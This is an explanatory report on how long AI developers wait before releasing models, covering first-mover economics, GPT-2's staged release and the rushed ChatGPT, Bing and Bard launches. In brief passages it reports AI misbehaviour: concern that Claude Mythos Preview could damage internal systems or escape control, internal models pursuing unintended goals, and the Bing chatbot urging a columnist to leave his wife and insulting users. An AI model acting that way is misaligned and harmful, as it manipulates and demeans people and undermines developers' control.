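# Competition between AI developers and the time they take before releasing a model

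## What is a deployment buffer, and why do AI developers have to choose one?

A deployment buffer is the period of restricted access between when a developer finishes an AI model and when everyone can use it. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend months training a model, then decide when to release it and to whom. During the buffer, staff and invited outsiders can look for faults while only a few people are exposed to them. These faults range from ordinary ones, such as a tendency to invent facts, to serious ones, such as giving detailed help with a cyberattack.

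In some industries, the government influences how long companies wait before release. Pharmaceutical companies in the United States must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with the rules for AI, under which most duties begin only when outsiders get access to a system. So for most models, the developer chooses the length of the buffer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise treats restricted access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead.

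A developer that waits may also lose users, revenue and standing to a rival that does not. Choosing how long to wait is hardest for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, because nobody has yet seen what happens when the public uses such a model.

### Inside the buffer

A buffer usually begins with an internal hold, when the developer keeps the model inside the company. Most of the testing window falls within this hold. During testing, staff or outside evaluators try to provoke dangerous answers, measure skills such as hacking, and watch how the model behaves on long tasks. The developer then begins a staged release, opening the model to successively larger groups, and can stop between steps.

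Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report released with Claude Mythos Preview, gives dates for one such sequence. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It limited access to partners that maintain important software, for security work only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

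According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only afterwards, in monitored internal use. This is some evidence that time itself matters, and that a developer cannot fully replace it by running more tests in a single day.

Different forms of staged release limit different things. A waiting list limits how many people have access, and vetting limits which people do. A country-by-country launch confines early problems to a few countries, though a fault that appears only in another language will stay hidden until later. Usage caps limit how much each person can do, which hampers a spammer who needs volume but doesn't help with a fault that shows up in a single conversation.

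Software engineers have long done something similar with ordinary updates. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for the practice: a way to give the change to a subset of a service, an evaluation of whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses the result. The last requirement is easy to neglect. A developer that admits people from its waiting list on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the first users report, does not meet it.

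A developer also needs to be able to withdraw access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered releases into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through other people's software, downloadable, and fully open. A developer controls the servers that run a hosted model, so it can shut out a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no one can recall them. In 2022, Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages of a release, and noted that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

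### Why a new car arrives slowly and a hosted model need not

The maker of a car or a washing machine gets a buffer whether it wants one or not, because it has to build, ship and sell each unit. According to DW's *Tesla's Model 3 slowed down* (2018), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised a production rate of 20,000 Model 3 cars a month. Tesla delivered 1,542 in the whole last quarter of 2017, according to its *TSLA Update Letter 2017 4Q*. Reservations held steady, so deliveries were limited by production rather than demand. A defect specific to that quarter's cars could have reached about 1,500 owners.

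New features spread more slowly still. Car makers introduced front automatic emergency braking in the 2006 model year. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that 28% of registered vehicles in the United States had it in 2023, and predicts 95% by 2045. Much of that delay comes from old cars staying on the road and from years when the feature was optional, so the figure shows how long physical goods take to turn over but is weak evidence about caution.

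A hosted model has no such built-in delay. Users reach it through a browser or an app, and the developer can admit every account holder on the first day by changing a setting. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch. Server capacity sets some limit, and a shortage of chips can lead a developer to cap usage for reasons unrelated to safety. But a developer with enough servers has to create any delay deliberately.

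Hosting also has the advantage of quick repair. A car maker has to recall vehicles one by one, while the developer of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends combining quick replacement with gradual access, which gives the developer time to watch for problems and reduces the harm if one turns up.

In a hypothetical case, engineers find and fix a model's fault on day ten. Exposure is the number of people with access multiplied by the number of days before the fix. If the developer admitted 100 million users at once, exposure is one billion user-days. If it admitted 1% of them, exposure is ten million user-days.

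The example overstates the benefit of staged release by assuming that the fault is found on day ten either way, when a hundred times as many users will usually find it sooner. Suppose instead that the fault appears only after ten million user-days of use, and that engineers then need five days to repair it. If everyone is admitted at once, the fault appears within hours, but 100 million people remain exposed during the repair, for a total of 510 million user-days. If 1% are admitted, the fault appears on day ten and is repaired by day fifteen, for a total of 15 million user-days, so staging still cuts exposure by a factor of 34.

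A very rare fault that takes a billion user-days to surface would appear only after 1,000 days among a million users, and no developer is likely to wait that long.

### GPT-2, the early model of the practice

Staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained four versions of different sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published only the smallest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because people might use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Axios' *Keeping AI away from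 the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it took the second step.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
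| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2 text |

OpenAI staged the release by model size, whereas developers today more often stage releases by groups of users. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back, so each smaller model served as a trial for the next larger one.

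*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four research institutions studied the model under special arrangements. OpenAI staff monitored online forums and saw people discuss misuse, but found none who seemed able to carry it out. Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI saw the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

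Many researchers thought the exercise was publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called it a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing its research, and that alarming headlines followed. Such headlines were still appearing on 5 November, when OpenAI released the final version and The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

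The early access for journalists does support the charge. But OpenAI also negotiated research agreements, published its partners' findings, including the unflattering ones, and kept going long after the first burst of attention. The record is consistent with OpenAI both wanting publicity and being genuinely worried.

People also dispute whether the delay achieved anything. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that another group could train an equivalent model for $50,000 to $100,000 and would need at least a couple of months. He welcomed the extra time, but pointed out that a foreign power could easily spend that much money on propaganda, while small groups that might build defences couldn't afford to.

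By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who rebuilt the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Other groups had released larger models before November, but OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case. By then its delay was keeping little from anyone, because a developer's buffer protects the public only as long as nobody else offers the same capability without one.

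At the end of the delay, OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. The delay may have worked, or the model may have been too weak to do much damage. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger thezvi called GPT-2 harmless and the original worry about it highly reasonable.

Part of OpenAI's aim was to give the public time to learn to distrust what it reads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes a similar period, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It is the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its spread to cheap, widely available ones. No single developer controls that period, whereas a deployment buffer applies to one company's release of one model.

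### Training, internal use and release

AI developers decide when to train a model, when to use it inside the company, and when to release it. Public debate often treats these as one decision, but they create different risks, which *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes. The paper is by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models. Once a model exists, someone can steal its weights, even if the developer stops further work. When staff begin to use the model, they may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it has access to company systems. Release adds the risks from malicious customers and mass adoption. Tests just before release, like crash tests for cars, mainly address the risks that release adds.

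Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before, or without, public release. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions based on who has access. It reserves the term for models that do privileged work in the laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, and uses "unreleased" for other models that are not public. The distinction matters for measuring a buffer because outsiders cannot tell whether a model spent two months sitting idle or writing the company's code.

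The second case seems to be common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that their makers appear to have used internally before release, and adds that some models may never leave the company. Kwon and Casper write that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and that developers use them to speed up work on the next model. So a company can postpone a release without slowing its research. A different policy, known as pacing, deliberately slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

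### Some terms from economics and game theory

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from releasing before rivals, beyond the sales made before they release. Early users may build habits, or whole businesses, around the first product and stay with it when a better one arrives. If they switch easily, the first developer gains only the revenue from the weeks before the rival's release.

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, someone who loses money to a scam written with an AI model may never have used the model or paid its maker. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to choose a shorter buffer than the public would want.

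In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting for itself, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Two developers are in this position if each would rather both tested for three months than both released early, but each gains by releasing early whether or not the other waits.

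## What does a developer gain by releasing first?

How much a developer gains by releasing first depends on how many early customers stay once rivals release their own models. Customer retention matters for how long a developer waits before release, because a company can absorb a few weeks of missed sales more easily than losing customers permanently.

### The economics of going first

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants routinely told companies to enter a new market before anyone else. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the research behind this advice and identified three possible sources of advantage. The first company to enter may keep a lead in technology through patents, secrecy or practice. It may take scarce assets, such as the best sites, before others can. Its customers may also face switching costs, which are the money,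 time and retraining needed to change supplier. In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it.

Late entrants have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. Sometimes a new technology lets them enter the market, or the pioneer is too attached to its existing methods to respond. A fast follower is a company that enters soon after the pioneer to use these advantages. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer.

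Studies disagree about how often pioneers win, partly because researchers measure different things. Among money market funds, first movers held 29.2% of the market on average, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. But many pioneers fail and drop out of the records, so Golder and Tellis searched old books and periodicals for the forgotten ones in 36 product categories. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) reports that Golder and Tellis found a failure rate of 47% among pioneers and an average market share of 10%. Early market leaders, which were not necessarily first, had a failure rate of 8% and an average share of 28%. Lieberman and Montgomery object that such counts depend on how one defines a market. For example, Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, although it pioneered plain-paper copiers.

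Whether a study finds an advantage to being first depends heavily on its method. VanderWerf and Mahon examined 90 published tests and identified practices that favour a positive result, such as judging success by market share. A test with none of the four practices they studied had an 8% chance of finding an advantage, and a test with all four had a 99% chance. Boulding and Christen, who looked at profits instead, found that pioneers earned more than followers for 12 to 14 years and less after that.

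Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He suggests that giant companies should usually be fast followers, and that small startups have little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI, because most of the studies concern new kinds of product, whereas a developer choosing a deployment buffer usually has a new generation of an existing product. Being first with a new generation can be profitable. Samsung repeatedly led with new generations of memory chips, earned high profits before rivals arrived, and spent them on the next generation. But a pioneer may lose its lead when the technology changes. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market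 share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman and Montgomery expect pioneers to be most vulnerable where products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which is better, as in much of the market for AI models.

The gain from releasing first also depends on the length of the lead. In their 1998 review, Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that first-mover advantages fade over time but are larger when competitors take longer to enter. For major innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986, competitors took an average of 3.4 years to enter. A deployment buffer lasts weeks or months, so on this evidence a developer that uses one should lose little permanently. The main reason to doubt this is that none of those older products could reach 100 million people in two months, as ChatGPT did.

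### Users' habits and the data they leave

The simplest lasting gain is user habit, since people learn how to phrase requests to one chatbot and may stop looking at others. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of chatbot users in late 2025, found some sign of this. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor.

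Habit may not explain all of that gap. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had often left by then, so those who stayed were bound to be fairly content. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 had come from ChatGPT.

The same survey suggests that few people stick to a single product out of habit. Of the respondents, 82.4% used at least two chatbots, and more than half used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. However, they recruited largely through online technology forums, whose users probably try new products more readily than most people. Network effects also look weak, since a chatbot can answer one person's question well even if nobody else uses it.

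Early users also supply data. A developer can learn from their conversations what people want and where the model fails, and use this to improve the next version. Economists call this kind of improvement learning by doing. In surveys, American companies typically rated learning by doing and lead time as better protection for an innovation than patents. Outsiders can't easily judge how much learning by doing helps AI developers, because the developers hold the data.

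A developer may be able to keep much of this gain while delaying a full release. The first million users admitted from a waiting list already produce an enormous number of conversations, and the next 99 million will often ask the same things. A developer that releases in stages therefore misses mainly the rare cases, while one that keeps its model internal for a long time gets almost no outside data. Usage data is thus a better reason to give some people early access than to give it to everyone.

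### Businesses that build on a model

Switching models should be harder for businesses. A company that builds software on a model writes instructions suited to it, tests the results and trains staff. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of demand for downloadable models, suggests that a version that has been through these steps may stay in use after stronger ones appear. The study offers this as a plausible explanation but does not test it.

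The best data on whether software developers switch models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed daily use there from January to April 2025. After each of three major releases, use of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but Fradkin saw no obvious fall in use of the competing models he compared. Two Google releases seemed to add to total use without reducing use of other models.

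If rivals' releases mostly draw new use or their own existing customers, a developer that waits loses less than it might fear. However, the evidence covers only three cases over three months, in a market that was growing fast enough to hide some losses.

A larger study points to a narrower but more durable advantage. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure use) of OpenRouter traffic. They grouped users by the month in which they first used a model, then counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank fast, but a few shrank more slowly. About 40% of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month.

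Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by supposing that no model can do certain tasks until a new one succeeds. Customers with such a task build their systems around the first model that works, and then have little reason to switch. On this account, a developer gains from being first to solve a problem, and the opportunity ends once rivals can solve it too. Being new is not enough to keep customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash spread quickly in Fradkin's data but never gained a loyal group of users in the later study.

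Researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study. OpenRouter sells access to many models, so it benefits if customers believe that no single model will dominate. Its customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they may be less loyal than businesses that buy directly from a developer. The study's explanation goes beyond its data, because the researchers could see how much people used a model but not what they asked it to do.

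Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggests that success doesn't depend entirely on the launch. Google had offered an experimental version since late March, with limits on how much each developer could use it, and by late April it had released a preview without those limits. The loyal group arrived only in June. The study may count the finished version as a separate model, but Google was still gaining lasting customers more than two months after the model first appeared.

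Many businesses avoid depending on one AI supplier. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its American business customers pay for. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 56.8% of these customers paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI.

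The lead among business customers has also shifted. A survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in mid-2025. A year later, OpenAI was regaining share among Ramp's customers, according to Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026). In October 2026, the share held by SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, to 6.3%.

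Averages may not show a developer's main worry, though. A developer whose best model is late could lose a lot of money from a few large customers, even if most of its customers never noticed the delay. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. The developers' newest and most capable models took 69.5% of spending in October.

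### Recruits and investors

A reputation for being ahead may help a developer hire researchers, who like to work on the best models. A company that recruits them early also keeps them from its rivals. Lieberman and Montgomery accept that a pioneer can gain this advantage but doubt that it lasts, because employees can leave. Rushing can also drive people away. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns about safety.

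A rival's next release can also undo investors' confidence. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell after a poor first showing of its chatbot Bard. But a company can gain permanently from a temporary rise in confidence if it sells shares before that confidence fades. Suppose a developer sells a 5% stake in a stock market listing, and releasing a model beforehand increases its valuation from $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion. The developer raises an extra $5 billion, which it keeps even if a competitor overtakes it a month later.

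These figures are invented, but developers do face this pressure. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and needed to keep offering better models to justify them. An accident shortly before a listing would do damage on a similar scale, so a careful company might decide to release later. But investors see a launch at once, and may never learn of an accident that longer testing prevented.

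### How long early leads have lasted

OpenAI had the clearest early lead of any developer. Its share of the chatbot market has since fallen a long way, though the size of the drop depends on how share is measured.

| What the firm counted | When | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic (Similarweb) | Spring 2025 | 77.6% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| Web traffic (Similarweb) | Spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | nearly 8% |
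| Use of AI assistants (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | about 10.3% |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | | |

ChatGPT's early lead seems to be eroding quickly, according to figures from Similarweb (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*) and Sensor Tower (Nolan, *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, 2026). But Graphite's estimate suggests that the lead is largely intact (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

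The estimates conflict less than they seem to. Sensor Tower's shares match its counts of monthly users, which Digital Today gives as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds far more to ChatGPT's sessions. Many people have probably tried a second chatbot while still doing most of their work in the first. That would give OpenAI an advantage from habit, though rivals can still attract its users.

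Google is the main example of a successful late start. Gemini, which was called Bard until February 2024, had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million by October, helped by a popular image generator, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT holds two thirds market share as Gemini and Grok gain ground*. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's chief executive put the number above 750 million in February 2026. This is much what Lieberman would predict of a giant company. Google could fund years of catching up and put Gemini into products that people already used. An equally late startup might not have survived.

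Anthropic had no such base, so its case is more informative. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that Claude's website had 148 million visits in August 2025 and 950 million a year later. Most of the increase came between January and April 2026, and visits have been flat since May. The share of new users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Almost none of the traffic came from paid advertising, so people were evidently willing to seek out a chatbot that had arrived after ChatGPT.

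These two recoveries show that a developer can start late and still succeed. They do not show how often late starters fail, because those that fail attract less attention, just as failed pioneers do. A well-timed release can still matter a lot in a market where one developer can quadruple its traffic in three months. Low switching costs make it easier for a developer to lose customers during a delay and to win them back afterward.

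### Putting a price on delay

A developer can combine these considerations in a simple estimate:

cost of delay = (weeks of delay × weekly margin) + (share of customers lost for good × their lifetime value)

The weekly margin is what the new model would earn each week, minus the cost of running it. Lifetime value is the profit the developer expects from all its customers for as long as they stay. The first term covers sales missed during the wait, and the second covers the loss of any first-mover advantage.

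Suppose a developer is considering an eight-week delay, the model would earn $20 million a week, and 2% of a customer base worth $10 billion would leave permanently. The delay would cost $160 million in missed sales and $200 million in lost customers, or $360 million in total.

Suppose an accident with the model would cost the company $5 billion. Waiting pays only if it reduces the chance of that accident by at least $360 million ÷ $5 billion, or 7.2 percentage points. But much of the harm would fall on other people. If the harm to everyone came to $50 billion and the company had to count all of it, a reduction of 0.72 percentage points would be enough.

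Between those two thresholds, a developer that follows its own interest releases too early. Testing that cut the risk by three percentage points would save the company an expected $150 million, less than half of what the delay costs it. The same testing would save everyone combined an expected $1.5 billion. The difference is an externality, and it arises even if the developer estimates every risk correctly.

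The answer is very sensitive to how many customers leave for good, which is also the hardest figure to know:

| Customers lost for good | Cost of an eight-week delay | Reduction in risk needed, counting only the company's loss | Reduction needed, counting everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | 3.2 points | 0.32 points |
| 2% | $360 million | 7.2 points | 0.72 points |
| 5% | $660 million | 13.2 points | 1.32 points |

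A developer can use the same method to estimate how long to wait. If the 2% leave at an even rate, each week costs $45 million, so another week of testing is worth it to the company if it removes at least 0.9 points of risk. The first weeks of testing will probably find the most serious faults, so a developer might easily justify two weeks of testing but not eight.

These sums may overstate what an established developer loses by waiting, because it can keep selling its previous model and forgoes only the extra margin the new one would have brought. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the overstatement could be large. But the formula leaves out investors' reactions, which might add billions to the cost for a developer about to list its shares.

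The formula also treats the 2% as fixed, but it depends on what other developers do. Customers can leave for a better model only if a rival has released one. If every developer waited the same eight weeks, the share lost for good would be close to zero, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the wait would fall from 7.2 points to 3.2.

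## What happened when ChatGPT, Bing and Bard were launched against each other?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, and Google began admitting people to Bard on 21 March. People often cite these launches as proof that rivalry shortens the time developers take before releasing a model. The companies' posts show what each offered and when, but their reasons are harder to establish because much of the evidence comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously.

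### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google could probably have released a chatbot well before OpenAI did. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in 2021, but didn't open either to the general public. In February 2023, an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat (2023) still described Google as cautious about who could use its AI.

Google's reasons for holding back its chatbot are disputed. Three people with knowledge of the process said that Google had judged Meena too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in April 2023. Google executives similarly testified at an antitrust trial that October that the company had tried to move slowly because the technology was dangerous. The US Department of Justice argued instead that Google had been far ahead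 and had held back for fear of losing its monopoly in search, as Alba and Nylen (2023) reported. A chatbot that answers directly gives people less reason to look at search results and the adverts beside them. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, has since argued in Semafor's *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* that Google's brand required a competitor to go first and get people used to less reliable answers.

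Both sides at the trial had an interest in their own version. The Justice Department pointed to how quickly Google produced AI tools once Microsoft had entered the market. That speed suggests Google could have moved earlier, but it doesn't show why it hadn't. All of these explanations may be partly true. A company that already dominates a market has little to gain from a product that might disrupt it, so it loses less by being cautious than a newcomer would. If that was true of Google, some of its long wait was not a safety measure.

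Google also stopped its own researchers from publishing warnings. In 2020 it blocked a paper by its leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, about the abusive and discriminatory text that large language models could produce. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the models' security and privacy risks. Concern about risk alone doesn't easily explain why Google blocked these papers.

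### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as an adapted version of a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, several months before the launch. OpenAI released the chatbot itself much sooner after finishing it.

In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), four OpenAI employees described on the record how the company decided to release ChatGPT. The team argued about timing, and some wanted to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model already in development, or at least for a more polished product. Meta had just taken its own bot, Galactica, offline because it produced false research. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, made the final decision to launch with two weeks of November left. He and Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought it was important to make AI available to people quickly.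 By then the team had built most of the system but had not tested it for security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

Before that, about 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype, and only around a tenth of them used it every day. A trial of that size can find only common faults. Even if all 50 had used the prototype daily for a month, they would have produced 1,500 user-days, which a million daily users produce in about two minutes.

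OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to get a million users. Most staff who guessed in an internal poll predicted between 10,000 and 50,000. The highest bet for the first week was 100,000, and many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Based on these estimates, OpenAI could have expected a waiting list capped at 100,000 people to turn away almost no one. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, so the cap would have kept out at least nine in ten of them while the company looked at what the first group had found.

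The board did not review the launch either. Helen Toner, who was on the board when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell*). She repeated this in court testimony in 2026 (Lopatto).

In its post, OpenAI explained the release as a way to learn from users, including about problems it did not yet know of, and did not mention competitors. It listed known faults, such as plausible but false answers, and warned that its content filter would miss some harmful text. It also ran a contest with prizes for useful feedback.

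Unnamed sources have given a different reason. The Verge notes earlier reporting that some of the team feared rivals would release first. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours that Anthropic, which was then holding back its first version of Claude, was working on a chatbot. He told staff to get a competing product out as fast as they could.

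In both accounts, the team had two weeks and waiting for GPT-4 was a real option, but the accounts differ on who forced the decision and why. Employees who speak on the record for their company have some reason to leave out a panic about a rival. The anonymous sources spoke during a bitter feud between the two companies, and outsiders can't check what they said. The dates fit, so the rumours probably brought the launch forward by about three and a half months, but the documents that would settle this are not public.

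### Google's code red

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". By then, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had taken nine days to decide that Google would prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023). By January, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year, The New York Times (2023) reported, citing a slide presentation and two unnamed people.

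Google also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing possible harms. The pressure also reached Meta, which had no chatbot in the contest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), drawing on six current and former employees of Google and Meta, reported that Meta's staff were circulating memos urging faster approval of AI products.

Some of the best evidence about the change inside Google is a recording that The New York Times reviewed. In it, Jen Gennai, who directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff about a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. She recalled that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said "Let's get in line." She added that some executives said they would maintain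 safety standards. Walker's exact words are uncertain because the recording is of her recollection, but she had no obvious reason to invent them for her own team.

### Bard and Bing, a day apart

Bove (2023) reports in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Pichai promised investors a public release "very soon", and that Google announced Bard the following week, on 6 February. In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai announced that Bard was opening to "trusted testers" and promised wider access in the coming weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power, so it could serve more people.

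Google suggested using Bard to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. In Google's publicity for the launch, Bard's answer to that request wrongly credited the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken nearly two decades before. Alphabet's shares fell 9% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion, while Microsoft's rose 3%, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*.

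The mistake may not explain the whole fall in the share price. Microsoft had just shown its own product, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of real competition in search. Shareholders, rather than users, bore the loss, because hardly anyone outside Google could use Bard yet.

Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts on 7 February (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*). It then gave access to a small but growing group of users, and within days some of them were publishing disturbing conversations with the chatbot. The best known was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported that the exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled".

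The trouble arose mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each one to five turns. Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported that the company was bringing the chatbot to phones by 22 February. Up to this point the preview had worked as a staged release should, since a limited group encountered the fault and Microsoft restricted the product before many more people had it. However, some users had encountered the same fault months earlier.

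### The test in India

In November 2022, users in India were already trying a version of the Bing chatbot and complaining about it on Microsoft's public support forum. The chatbot called one of them, Gupta, "irrelevant and doomed" and, when he mentioned sharing screenshots, "delusional or paranoid". Fortune (2023) and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* both described the test after the February launch. A Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had been testing the chatbot before then.

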